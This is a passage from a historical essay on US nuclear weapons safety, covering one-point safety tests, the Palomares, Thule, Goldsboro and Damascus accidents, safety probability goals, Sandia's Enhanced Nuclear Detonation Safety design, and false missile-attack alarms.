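The problem became serious in the mid-1950s. Until then, designers could usually keep some or all of the nuclear material away from the high explosive. Thorn and Westervelt describe how boosting changed this. The United States first tested boosting in 1951 and first tried it in the fission trigger of a hydrogen bomb in 1955. A boosted weapon contains small amounts of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. Once fission has heated them enough, they fuse and release a burst of neutrons, which split much more of the uranium or plutonium. This made weapons smaller, lighter and more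 efficient, but it was often difficult or impossible to fit a mechanism for separating the nuclear material from the explosive, so the weapon had to be safe even when fully assembled.

The computers and physical models were too poor to calculate reliably whether a design was safe, so the laboratories had to set off the high explosive at one point and measure the nuclear yield. The yield would be essentially zero if the design was safe, but might be equivalent to tons of high explosive if it wasn't.

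### Safety tests with a nuclear yield

The U.S. Department of Energy lists 33 safety experiments from November 1955 to October 1958. Nine had no nuclear yield, and five had yields between 1 and 726 grams. The other 19 had yields of at least 0.2 tons (400 pounds), 100 times the four-pound threshold. Eleven of these exceeded ten tons.

| Safety test | Date | Nuclear yield |
|---|---|---|
| Project 56 No. 4 | January 1956 | 1 ton |
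| Pascal-A | July 1957 | 56 tons |
| Coulomb-B | September 1957 | 300 tons |
| Pascal-C | December 1957 | 38 tons |
| Coulomb-C | December 1957 | 500 tons |
| Hidalgo | October 1958 | 77 tons |
| Neptune | October 1958 | 115 tons |

Nuclear Weapon Archive describes Coulomb-C, which had the largest of these yields at 500 tons, as a deliberate overtest, so it should not count as a safety failure. The Department of Energy lists the yields but not what the laboratories had predicted, so we can't tell from its list exactly how many were unplanned.

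Before some tests, the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it expected no significant nuclear yield. Several of these tests produced one anyway. People as far away as Los Angeles asked about fallout, and there were complaints from Hollywood about spoiled film. In January 1958 Alfred Starbird of the commission raised the matter with Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos.

A yield of 300 tons is small for a nuclear weapon, but by the cube-root rule it would cause severe damage out to about a sixth of a mile and light damage out to about a mile. If a weapon with the same flaw as the Coulomb-B device had burned on a runway and its high explosive had gone off at the wrong point, it could have caused a nuclear explosion about five times as powerful as the accidental blast at Medina.

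The safety tests show that high explosive going off at one point can cause a nuclear yield, depending on the weapon's design. Someone who knew only the accident list might conclude that it never does.

But 19 out of 33 is not the chance that an accident would cause a nuclear explosion, because the laboratories were testing unfinished designs and chose where to start the detonation. A bad result was a reason to change the design before the military got it. Thorn and Westervelt report that more than a third of Los Alamos's 29 tests of boosted designs between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests, and that bad results sometimes led to many more development tests.

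### Weapons already in service

Attempts to fix the designs did not always work. The last test series before the United States suspended testing on October 31, 1958, dealt almost entirely with one-point safety. Some designs seemed to pass and others did not, for reasons nobody yet understood. The United States continued to produce and deploy some of the designs it believed were safe.

In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that test results seemed to depend critically on which point of the high explosive went off first. A design could pass when testers detonated it at one spot and fail at another. They warned that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, "may not be one-point safe". This raised doubts about the safety of four weapon systems that had gone into service in 1958. The military halted some production and put severe limits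 on how crews could handle the weapons.

Los Alamos could not run ordinary nuclear tests to settle the question, so it proposed what it called hydronuclear experiments. The team would start with a weapon's high explosive and too little nuclear material for a chain reaction, then repeat the experiment with slightly more material each time until they detected neutrons multiplying. From that trend they could work out how the complete weapon would behave, without setting off a real nuclear explosion.

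President Eisenhower approved the plan on the understanding that no experiment's nuclear yield would exceed the energy of one pound of high explosive. The first experiment took place on January 12, 1960, underground at a remote part of the laboratory. Los Alamos carried out 35 in all, and the largest released the energy of four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

The doubts proved justified. By luck, the laboratory had fully tested a safer version of one weapon before the suspension, and the military could refit its stockpile with it. Another weapon had not yet entered production, and its safe version had to wait until testing resumed in late 1961.

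Thorn and Westervelt say the refitted weapon was the type involved at Palomares. Without the refit, they write, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion there would have been "more than a thousand times greater".

This is probably the most important claim anyone has made about the accident record, but it is difficult to use because it is a ratio and they do not give either probability. If the modified bomb only just met the standard of one in a million, the older version's chance would have been more than one in a thousand each time its high explosive detonated. The real numbers could be much lower. They were also defending nuclear testing, and concluded that a country relying on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" without it. Still, the basic story is unflattering to their laboratory, which had let weapons into service that it later found it could not vouch for.

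From 1958 until the refit, American forces had weapons that might have produced a nuclear yield in a bad enough crash. No crash set off the high explosive in one of them at the wrong point. The lack of a nuclear explosion in those years is evidence of both luck and good design, though it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

### Nuclear energy without an explosion

Two fatal accidents at Los Alamos fit none of these categories. In August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it. He dropped a brick onto the core, which started a chain reaction. He pulled the stack apart but died of radiation sickness 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same core when the screwdriver he was using to hold it open slipped. He died nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived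 the immediate effects.

These were criticality accidents, in which nuclear material briefly sustains an unintended chain reaction. Each released less energy than a quarter of a pound of TNT, and nothing exploded. The core warmed up and expanded, and Daghlian and Slotin separated the parts by hand.

There was no official definition of a nuclear explosion, so Thorn and Westervelt suggested that an event should count as one only if fission releases at least as much energy per gram as high explosive does, about one kilocalorie. The larger of the two accidents released only around a hundredth of that amount per gram of the core, which weighed about 14 pounds.

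So neither accident was a nuclear explosion, and both happened before the official list begins in 1950. But they show that even experts in a laboratory can set off a chain reaction in weapon material by mistake. Los Alamos moved such experiments to a building that staff operated by remote control from a quarter of a mile away.

### Palomares

On the morning of January 17, 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert was refueling at 31,000 feet near the village of Palomares in southern Spain. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says the bomber approached the tanker too fast and hit the refueling boom. An explosion killed all four people on the tanker. The bomber broke up, and three of its seven crew members died. Debris fell across Palomares but killed no one there.

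The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs of 1.5 megatons each. One came down by parachute and landed almost undamaged. The high explosive in two others detonated on impact, according to the Department of Defense, and scattered plutonium over nearby farms. (Thorn and Westervelt mention only one such detonation.) The fourth bomb parachuted into the Mediterranean.

American teams found the three bombs on land within about a day. The search for the fourth took almost three months and involved nearly 12,000 people and two small submarines. On March 2, officials reluctantly admitted that the bomb was missing. Six days later the American ambassador, Angier Biddle Duke, swam at a nearby beach to show that the water was safe. "If this is radioactivity, I love it!" he told reporters. The Navy raised the bomb on April 7 and let journalists photograph it. The *New York Times* reported that the American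 military had never before shown a nuclear weapon to the public.

The main danger was breathing in or swallowing plutonium dust, rather than the water. Reese explains that plutonium gives off alpha particles, which can't get through clothing or the outer layer of skin, so a few days near it carries only a small risk. Even a speck that stays in the body can be a long-term concern, but it causes no immediate sickness. Because the danger comes from dust, the official advice after such an accident is usually to stay indoors until it settles.

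American troops removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation and shipped it to South Carolina, but they left a good deal of plutonium behind. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says the soil came from 650 acres, which works out to only about two tons an acre. Stripping the topsoil from the whole area would have produced much more, so the troops must have taken most of it from the most contaminated patches.

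Spain is still dealing with the contamination. The United States paid residents $600,000 soon after the accident, and by 2006 it had spent about $12 million, or $300,000 a year, helping Spain monitor the area. That year Spanish researchers found radioactive snails there, and an American diplomatic cable reported that Spain thought the contamination might be worse than it had believed. Part of the land remained fenced off. In 2015 the two governments signed a non-binding statement of intent to finish the cleanup, but in 2023 Spain was still asking the United States to remove the contaminated soil.

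Some American veterans say the plutonium they breathed in during the cleanup caused lifelong health problems. This is very hard to prove or disprove for one person, because a cancer caused by plutonium decades ago looks much like any other. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1990s paper by the campaign group Los Alamos Study Group, complained that nobody had studied illness and death among the crews who cleaned up after nuclear weapons accidents.

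The PACT Act of 2022, which expanded health care and benefits for veterans, covers those who took part in the cleanups at Palomares and Thule. If they develop certain cancers, the government now presumes that radiation during their service was the cause. Surviving veterans no longer have to prove that link themselves, but the law does not establish how many people the accidents made ill.

### Thule

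Airborne alert flights continued for two years after the Palomares accident, until another B-52 crashed with four hydrogen bombs on board.

On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of a bomber near Thule Air Base in northwestern Greenland. The crew tried to reach the runway but had to bail out, and one of the seven died. The aircraft hit the sea ice about seven miles from the base and burned. All four bombs were lost in the explosion and fire, and plutonium spread over the ice with the burning fuel. (Thule also had a radar that watched for Soviet missiles, so the crash was a threat to the American warning system too.)

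The contaminated ice was easier to remove than the contaminated farmland in Spain. Over four months, working in the cold and at first in polar darkness, crews collected 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris, enough to fill nearly three Olympic swimming pools. They could not reach whatever had sunk through the ice. The United States took the collected material home for storage. The Department of Defense says that environmental samples gave normal readings afterwards, but it acknowledges that an unknown amount of contamination had dispersed.

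The diplomatic damage was arguably greater than at Palomares. Greenland belongs to Denmark, which had a policy of allowing no nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime. The crash showed that American bombers had been carrying them there. A scandal followed in Denmark in 1995, when the public learned that the then prime minister, H. C. Hansen, had quietly let the Americans know in 1957 that he would not object to nuclear weapons at Thule.

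Danish civilians from the base worked on the cleanup, and many later blamed it for cancers and other illnesses. In 1995 the Danish government paid compensation to about 1,700 workers. As with the American veterans, the payments do not show that the cleanup made any of them ill.

Two crashes in two years had made airborne alert much harder to defend to allies, and this helped to end it in 1968.

Weapon designers also changed the bombs. Thorn and Westervelt explain that many newer weapons use insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire and scatter plutonium. Some also have what the Department of Defense calls a fire-resistant pit, a metal shell around the nuclear material that should withstand burning jet fuel at 1,200 degrees Celsius for several hours. Both changes were meant mainly to prevent plutonium contamination like that at Palomares, since one-point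 safety was already supposed to prevent a nuclear explosion.

### Which accident was the worst?

The answer depends on what one counts.

| Accident | Deaths | Contamination | Explosion of weapons or parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scorpion*, 1968 | 99 | Weapons never recovered | None known |
| Fairfield-Suisun, 1950 | 19 | None reported | High explosive of one bomb |
| Palomares, 1966 | 7 | 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation removed | High explosive of two bombs |
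| Goldsboro, 1961 | 3 | None detected | None |
| Thule, 1968 | 1 | 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and debris removed | High explosive of four bombs |
| Medina, 1963 | 0 | Slight | About 60 tons of high explosive |

Ranking the accidents by deaths mostly measures crew size and how badly the aircraft or submarine failed. The 99 men on the *Scorpion* would have died even if it had carried no nuclear weapons. The cause of the 19 deaths at Fairfield-Suisun is less clear, because the official summary does not give separate figures for those killed in the crash and those killed when the bomb exploded.

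The Los Alamos Study Group used a count of deaths to argue that nuclear weapons safety gets too much attention. It wrote that nobody is known to have been hurt by a nuclear weapon in an accident, with the possible exception of cleanup crews and people near the sites. The people injured at Florence are a counterexample, and some of the dead at Fairfield-Suisun may be too. The group also estimated that the risk of death from a nuclear weapons accident was about a million times smaller than the risk from other accidents. If that estimate is based on past deaths, it leaves out the main reason to worry about these weapons, which is that a rare accident could kill tens of thousands of people at once.

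Contamination depends mainly on whether the weapon contained plutonium. The bomb at Kirtland was designed to be far more powerful than those at Palomares, but its capsule was not inside, and the detonation of its high explosive left hardly any radioactivity. The consequences also depend on where the plutonium lands. A few pounds on a Spanish tomato field can cause problems for 60 years, while a whole weapon at the bottom of the Pacific may never cause any known problems.

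Medina was the most powerful explosion among the 32 accidents on the official list, but it killed nobody. None of the 32 produced any nuclear yield. The two criticality accidents at Los Alamos, which are not on the list, did release nuclear energy, but too little to break a window.

None of these rankings measures how close a weapon came to a nuclear explosion. In the Goldsboro accident, two multi-megaton bombs fell from a B-52 as it broke apart. Three people died, but there was no detectable contamination and no explosion of any kind.

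## How close Goldsboro and Damascus came to a nuclear explosion

How close a weapon in an accident is to a nuclear explosion depends on how many of its safeguards still work and how easily the same accident could defeat them. One safeguard that fails in one crash in a million gives more protection than three that all fail in the same fire. The chance of an explosion is the chance that the first remaining safeguard fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on for the rest.

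How close an accident came to a nuclear explosion has little to do with how dramatic it looked. The Kirtland bomb blew a large hole in the ground, but without its capsule it could not have caused a nuclear explosion. When a Minuteman warhead fell 75 feet down its silo in South Dakota in 1964, the part that held the batteries tore loose. According to the Department of Defense, this removed every source of power, so the fall probably made the warhead safer. Engineers worried more about the recovery. The National Security Archive describes their alarm that static electricity might set something off while a crane lifted the warhead out. The crew hoisted it in a nylon cargo net.

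### Goldsboro, January 1961

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft broke up, and three of its eight crew members died. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from the plane, each with a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

According to the Defense Department's brief 1981 summary of the Goldsboro accident, one bomb's parachute opened and it landed with little damage, while the other fell freely and broke apart. There was no explosion. Crews dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland for a missing part that contained uranium, then gave up, and the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there. The department noted in its summaries of three other accidents from 1959 to 1961 that safety devices had worked as designed, but it made no such remark about Goldsboro. According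 to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*, the Air Force reported at the time that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

Sandia's engineers examined the Goldsboro bombs and reported on them in February 1961, and the government released a much fuller version of their report in 2021. The bomber's breakup had pulled out safety pins that a crew member would normally have had to remove. The bomb whose parachute opened then went through much the same sequence as it would have after a deliberate release, except that a switch the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe". That setting prevented a detonation when the bomb landed.

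The other bomb did not get as far toward exploding because its parachute did not open. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) reports that the crash turned the indicator on this bomb's safety switch from "safe" to "armed", but also damaged the electrical contacts, so the switch could not have completed the circuit. The archive at first identified this bomb as the one that had come closest to exploding. Two days later, after hearing from Schlosser, it corrected this to the bomb that landed almost intact.

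Several published accounts have confused the two bombs. The Independent reported that the accident had put both into "armed" mode, which Sandia's findings contradict. *The final switch*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), quotes a 1987 Sandia review according to which the second bomb's high explosive detonated on impact. This is almost certainly a mistake. The official summary and *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, by the Sandia engineer Raymond Wolfgang (2012), both rule out any explosion.

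### Was it only one switch?

The best-known judgment on Goldsboro comes from Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department. In a secret 1969 memo, which Schlosser obtained and Connecticut Public (2013) reported, Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. He counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb and wrote that the accident had defeated three. Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) says five out of six were defeated, and attributes this to the wrong bomb. The total depends on what one counts as a separate device, but in both versions only one mechanism was left.

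The danger at Goldsboro was that the bomb's own firing system would detonate the explosive as designed, producing the full yield. Some people who read about the memo argued that an implosion bomb is very hard to set off by accident, because its explosive has to detonate at many points at once. That is a good argument only about a bomb that burns or hits the ground hard. Others replied that the bomb had no nuclear core, but Wellerstein points out that they were thinking of the bomb lost near Savannah in 1958.

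A better objection is that the switch did its job. Sandia's engineers acknowledged this in an internal film. One of them said that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that every switch but one had operated. The crew had left the switch on "safe" because that was the correct setting for a peacetime flight.

This kind of switch had operated accidentally in some 30 incidents, according to the film. Weaver explains that a short circuit could move it, as could a crew member who bumped the control or played with it out of boredom.

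We cannot calculate a probability from thirty incidents without knowing how many times one could have occurred. If crews had loaded such bombs 30,000 times, a figure invented for illustration, the switch would have been in the wrong position about once in a thousand loadings. The chance was presumably higher in an aircraft that was breaking apart, with broken wires touching. Robert McNamara, who had just become secretary of defense when the accident happened, said two years later that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. This is a fair lay description of how the last safeguard could have failed.

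The failures of the other three safeguards were linked. Most of these safeguards existed to distinguish a bomb sitting in an aircraft from one falling toward a target, and this bomb was falling. Once the breakup had pulled the pins and released the bomb, the remaining arming steps followed. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because sealed-pit weapons had "four separate control mechanisms". But in this type of accident, a single event could defeat several of them.

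Jones was right about how few safeguards remained, but he did not show that an explosion was likely. If the switch had one chance in a thousand of failing, the bomb would almost certainly have landed without exploding, but that would still be a terrible risk to take with a four-megaton bomb. It would have exploded at ground level, and Wellerstein estimates that the fallout could have been fatal across nearly a thousand square miles.

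The Air Force could have avoided part of the problem at Goldsboro. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, reports that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to such an accident, and that the kits were on their way to the Air Force when the B-52 crashed. The modification removed the lanyards that let the crew pull the bombs' safety pins from the cockpit. At Goldsboro, the lanyards pulled the pins when the aircraft twisted. After the accident, the Air Force took these bombs off alert until it had modified them. As far as Stevens knew, nobody had the job of checking whether such safety changes reached the weapons on time.

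### Damascus, September 1980

The accident at Damascus, Arkansas, began on the evening of September 18, 1980, when a maintenance crew went into the silo of a Titan II missile carrying a nine-megaton warhead. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015), the workers had forgotten the right wrench and took an unauthorized one that had been used as a doorstop. Its socket, which weighed about nine pounds, came off and fell some 70 or 80 feet, then bounced into the missile and punctured a fuel tank.

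The Air Force evacuated the missile complex, and about 1,400 people left the surrounding area. Specialists arrived from Little Rock Air Force Base. Around three in the morning, about eight and a half hours after the puncture, the fuel vapor exploded. The explosion killed one member of the team and injured 21 other Air Force personnel. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* records that six servicemen later received medals for heroism, including one named Kennedy whom the Air Force had first reprimanded.

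The explosion threw the silo's 740-ton door about 600 feet and blew the warhead out of the silo. According to Arms Control Wonk, the warhead landed 100 feet from the entry gate. The Center for Defense Information says it flew 600 feet, in a passage reprinted by *The Broken Arrow Project*, an online collection on these accidents. Both may be right, since the first distance is measured from the gate and the second presumably from the silo. The Department of Defense reported only that crews recovered the warhead intact and that there was no radioactive contamination.

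The Damascus warhead stayed intact, which is reassuring but doesn't show how many safeguards were left. The official summary doesn't count them, as Jones did for Goldsboro. People who think the warhead was safe can point out that nothing in the summary suggests arming had begun. A missile warhead can also have sensors that respond to a real launch, and this missile never launched.

In the mid-1970s, Sandia, a laboratory inside the weapons program, identified four weapons that needed attention on a "time urgent" basis because of concerns about accidental nuclear detonation. One was the B53 bomb, whose missile version, the W53, was the warhead at Damascus. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but according to the National Security Archive, a Sandia review published in 1987 still listed all four weapons as a concern.

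This is an indirect reason for doubt about the Damascus warhead, because a bomb and a warhead can share their nuclear parts but have different electrical systems, and Sandia worried mainly about how electrical systems behave in fires and crashes. The explosion may have come nowhere near setting off the warhead, or the fire and blast may have put it in a condition that nobody had tested. Engineers could name the one thing that had prevented a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro, but the public record does not support such a specific claim about Damascus, even though that accident looked far worse.

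### One in a million and one in a billion

Neither accident involved weapons designed to meet the numerical safety goals the United States uses today, which date from 1968. Officials had tried several other goals before then.

In the 1950s, a Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. Weaver reports that it recommended a maximum chance of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. A second study put the chance at one in 10 million over the life of a weapon in storage. But for weapons loaded on aircraft, its figures implied that each decade there was a one in five chance of a hydrogen bomb going off, and that an atomic bomb was certain to. A 1959 Sandia study called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

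By the late 1960s, a typical requirement allowed a one in a million chance of a nuclear detonation caused by a random component failure. It did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who chaired the committee linking the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, saw that this could be embarrassing. Stevens reconstructs the arithmetic. If the figure applied to each weapon and there were 10,000 weapons, the national risk would be:

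10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

No one in authority could accept a one in a hundred chance. Sandia's designers explained that they had meant one in a million for each weapon in each accident. Walske therefore kept that figure for accidents and asked for a much stricter one in everyday conditions, one in a billion over each weapon's lifetime. The total risk from 10,000 weapons would then be one in 100,000, which seemed tolerable.

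Walske issued both goals in a letter dated March 14, 1968. They apply until the weapon receives the signal that begins arming or, for a missile warhead, until launch. In Wolfgang's version, an explosion counts if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, the same threshold as for one-point safety.

Wolfgang presents the goals as a response to the accidents of the 1950s and 1960s, which fits the timing of Walske's letter, less than two months after the crash at Thule. But Stevens dates the discussions to 1967, before Thule, and describes Walske's concern as largely about ambiguous wording and how the public might read it. The numbers came from working backward from a total risk that officials thought they could defend, not from measuring how safe any weapon was. Walske's letter also relayed the understanding that the new standards would not add to the time or cost of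 developing weapons.

The safety goal for accidents can matter more than the goal for normal conditions, even though the latter looks stricter. Suppose ten accidents involve two weapons each. If every weapon just meets the accident goal, the total chance of a nuclear explosion is 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. That is twice the lifetime risk from all 10,000 weapons in normal conditions.

### How one fire can defeat several safeguards

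Nobody can check a one in a million failure rate by testing whole systems. Wolfgang estimates that the tests would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the weapons program would ever build. Designers instead use two or more safety systems, each with a much higher failure rate. If each system fails in one accident out of a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one out of a million. A third such system brings the figure down to one in a billion.

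As with satellites and radars, this calculation is wrong if the failures have a common cause. Suppose each system fails in 1,000 out of a million accidents, and 100 of those failures are caused by intense fires, which always make both systems fail. The two systems then fail together in those 100 accidents, plus about one more by coincidence.

| Number of safety systems | Chance that all fail, if failures are independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures come from a shared fire |
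|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

The figures are invented, but they show why the assumption matters so much. Each system fails only once in a thousand accidents, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. The shared fire makes both systems fail together about 100 times as often as multiplying their failure rates suggests, and adding a third system hardly helps.

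A single fault could arm the safety switches of several bombs at once. In 1962, a crew at an overseas base unloaded four hydrogen bombs from an aircraft and found all four safety switches in the armed position. Four independent failures would have been an almost impossible coincidence. Paul Souder, a Sandia engineer, spent seven months tracing the cause to a single loose nut, which had caused a short circuit in a junction box on the aircraft and bypassed the crew's control. The Pentagon did not classify the event as an accident, because it did not meet the definition.

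Fire was worse, because it could change the circuits. Around 1970, Sandia heated and burned weapon components to see how they behaved. Designers had relied on plastic insulation to keep circuits apart, but Stevens reports that over a certain range of temperatures, all the types of circuit-board insulation tested could char and conduct electricity. Boards melted, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Electricity could therefore follow paths that were not on the circuit diagram.

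Stevens had also lost patience with the probabilities contractors were calculating for him. Some were as low as one in 100 billion, with no body of failure data to support them. His department tried to trace every way a fairly simple electrical system could fail, using an imaginary electric stove so that the work would not be secret, but found that even a stove had far too many possible failures to check.

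### Changes to the weapons

Sandia responded with a design approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It relies on physical properties that engineers can test, so they don't have to predict every possible accident. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the parts that could start a detonation. Electricity can get through only at a "strong link", a switch that opens the path only for a pattern of signals that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a vital part that stops working early in a fire, before the barriers can fail. Wolfgang compares it to the small glass or metal part in a fire sprinkler that gives way when heated.

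The weak link addresses the problem of shared causes by disabling the weapon before a fire gets hot enough to threaten the barriers. Designers still have to show that the parts fail in the right order, and Weaver acknowledges that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex systems.

It took decades to apply these ideas to the stockpile. In early 1974, two Sandia vice presidents opposed refitting older bombs, arguing that it would suggest Sandia's work had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway and that the money could go to research. Another vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that November to recommend retiring or refitting seven types of air-delivered weapon. Until then, he wanted the military to keep them on quick-reaction alert only when absolutely necessary for national security.

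Stevens describes the response as mostly "delaying actions". Sandia showed officials a display of burned and crushed weapon parts, and some of them were furious. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that further studies and gradual improvement were acceptable because no accidental detonation had ever occurred. That was a weak reason to wait, because the tests had just shown that engineers did not understand how the older weapons would behave in a fire, and the absence of detonations could have been luck.

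New safety hardware did not always provide its full benefit. An early bomb with the enhanced system, a version of the B61, was carried in Europe by F-4 fighters that could not send the special signal in flight. Stevens wanted ground crews to send the signal as late as possible, but the Air Force chose to bypass the device when it loaded the bombs. The bombs therefore stood on alert without one of their two main protections against an accidental nuclear detonation.

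In 1990, more than 20 years after Sandia began this work, only half of the weapons in the stockpile had the enhanced system. The W69, the warhead of a short-range missile carried by B-52s, caused particular concern. Officials had avoided questions about its safety until Sandia's directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported on it. According to the National Security Archive, at the end of 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney permanently banned crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

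By 2014, Weaver thought the safety of the American arsenal had improved greatly and seemed "fairly robust". Most specialists at a 2012 workshop were more worried about command systems and security than about the warheads. But the program to modernize the B61 bomb had set aside some of the larger safety improvements engineers proposed, because they would have cost too much and taken too long.

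## False alarms of missile attack

For a false alarm to start a nuclear war, duty officers, senior commanders and finally a head of government would all have to mistake it for a real attack, or at least fail to correct the mistake. How close a false alarm came to causing a war therefore depends on how far up the chain of command it got and on what could still have stopped it.

### The path of an alarm

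Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the American path as it stood at the time. The two senators had investigated a run of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Counting the launch decision itself, the path had five steps:

1. A sensor detects something. In a real attack, satellites should do so first and radars some minutes later.
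2. Duty officers at four command posts examine the data. The posts belonged to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon; and a backup for the Pentagon in Maryland. If anything looks odd, the officers hold a "missile display conference" by telephone.
3. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It can also order steps to protect the forces, such as getting a command aircraft off the ground.
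4. If the threat persists, a "missile attack conference" brings in the president.
5. The president decides whether to launch.

The fourth step could quickly follow the third. According to a February 1977 White House table published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference would immediately become a missile attack conference if NORAD rated the threat as medium or high.

Strategic Air Command did not have to wait for any of this. At the first sign of an attack, it sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because bombers on the ground were easy targets. In *False Missile Alerts*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown (1980) told President Jimmy Carter that this was a necessary consequence of ending airborne alert. Bombers that wait on the ground have to react to every warning, however unlikely it turns out to be. Ending airborne alert stopped one kind of accident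 but involved armed bombers in more false alarms.

The Soviet path was longer. Podvig describes an alarm going from the satellite or radar center to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defense Forces and then to the General Staff. The system graded alarms, for example as "a single target" or "a massive launch", and seems to have sent some up the chain automatically. The duty officer at the General Staff would then set up a call between the political and military leaders, probably the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could use their portable terminals, known as nuclear suitcases, to send the preliminary command that enabled the forces to carry out a launch order.

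Podvig thinks leaders might have been fairly willing to take this step, since it did not itself launch any missiles. But it removed a safeguard and authorized at least one reserve command post to order a launch on its own if the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff. Soviet officials discussed a version that would have ordered a launch automatically, often called the Dead Hand, but according to Podvig the system never operated that way.

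### Thousands of conferences

American duty officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, about four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, about twelve a day. In most cases a sensor had picked up heat from something other than a threatening missile. The satellites have to be sensitive enough never to miss a launch, so they also detect similar heat from other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground. Officers held some conferences only because technicians were moving or adjusting a sensor and expected odd readings. Soviet test launches also appeared on the screens, but Brown explained that their tracks generally went in harmless directions, so officers dismissed them quickly.

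The officers used these conferences to establish that nothing was wrong, so the total mainly measures their workload and should not be read as a count of near misses. Over the same 18 months they held another 147 conferences, about two a week, to evaluate something that might have threatened North America. Even these nearly always ended at the second step. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and as of October 1980 there had never been a missile attack conference.

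| Date | What the system reported | What was really there |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A missile from a submarine off the West Coast | An old rocket body about to fall out of orbit |
| November 9, 1979 | A mass attack | A test scenario on a live display |
| March 14, 1980 | A missile that might reach North America | Soviet missiles on a training launch |
| June 3, 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A faulty computer chip |

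In the first case, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom reported later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Although such a missile would have hit only water, Odom found the call "chilling" and said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

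In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched real missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. At first it seemed that one of them might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness, and the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war had begun to roll.

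The other two threat assessment conferences resulted from faults in NORAD's own equipment. NORAD officials thought such errors might happen two or three times a year, but nobody recorded them before June 1980. These errors were potentially more dangerous than a strange reading from one sensor, because they could show officers a false attack of any size.

### The moon and the test data

In an early false alarm, in October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) notes that people quickly recognized that the report was false. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away takes about a thirtieth of a second, but one from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. The equipment presumably matched the moon's echoes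 with pulses sent after the ones that produced them, which made the moon seem far closer than it was. The United States had no infrared warning satellites in service yet, so officers could not check the radar against a second kind of sensor.

In November 1979, NORAD was testing software on a computer connected to its live warning system when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the real displays in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon. The displays showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the pattern was that of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and missiles, as expected from a simulation designed to be realistic.

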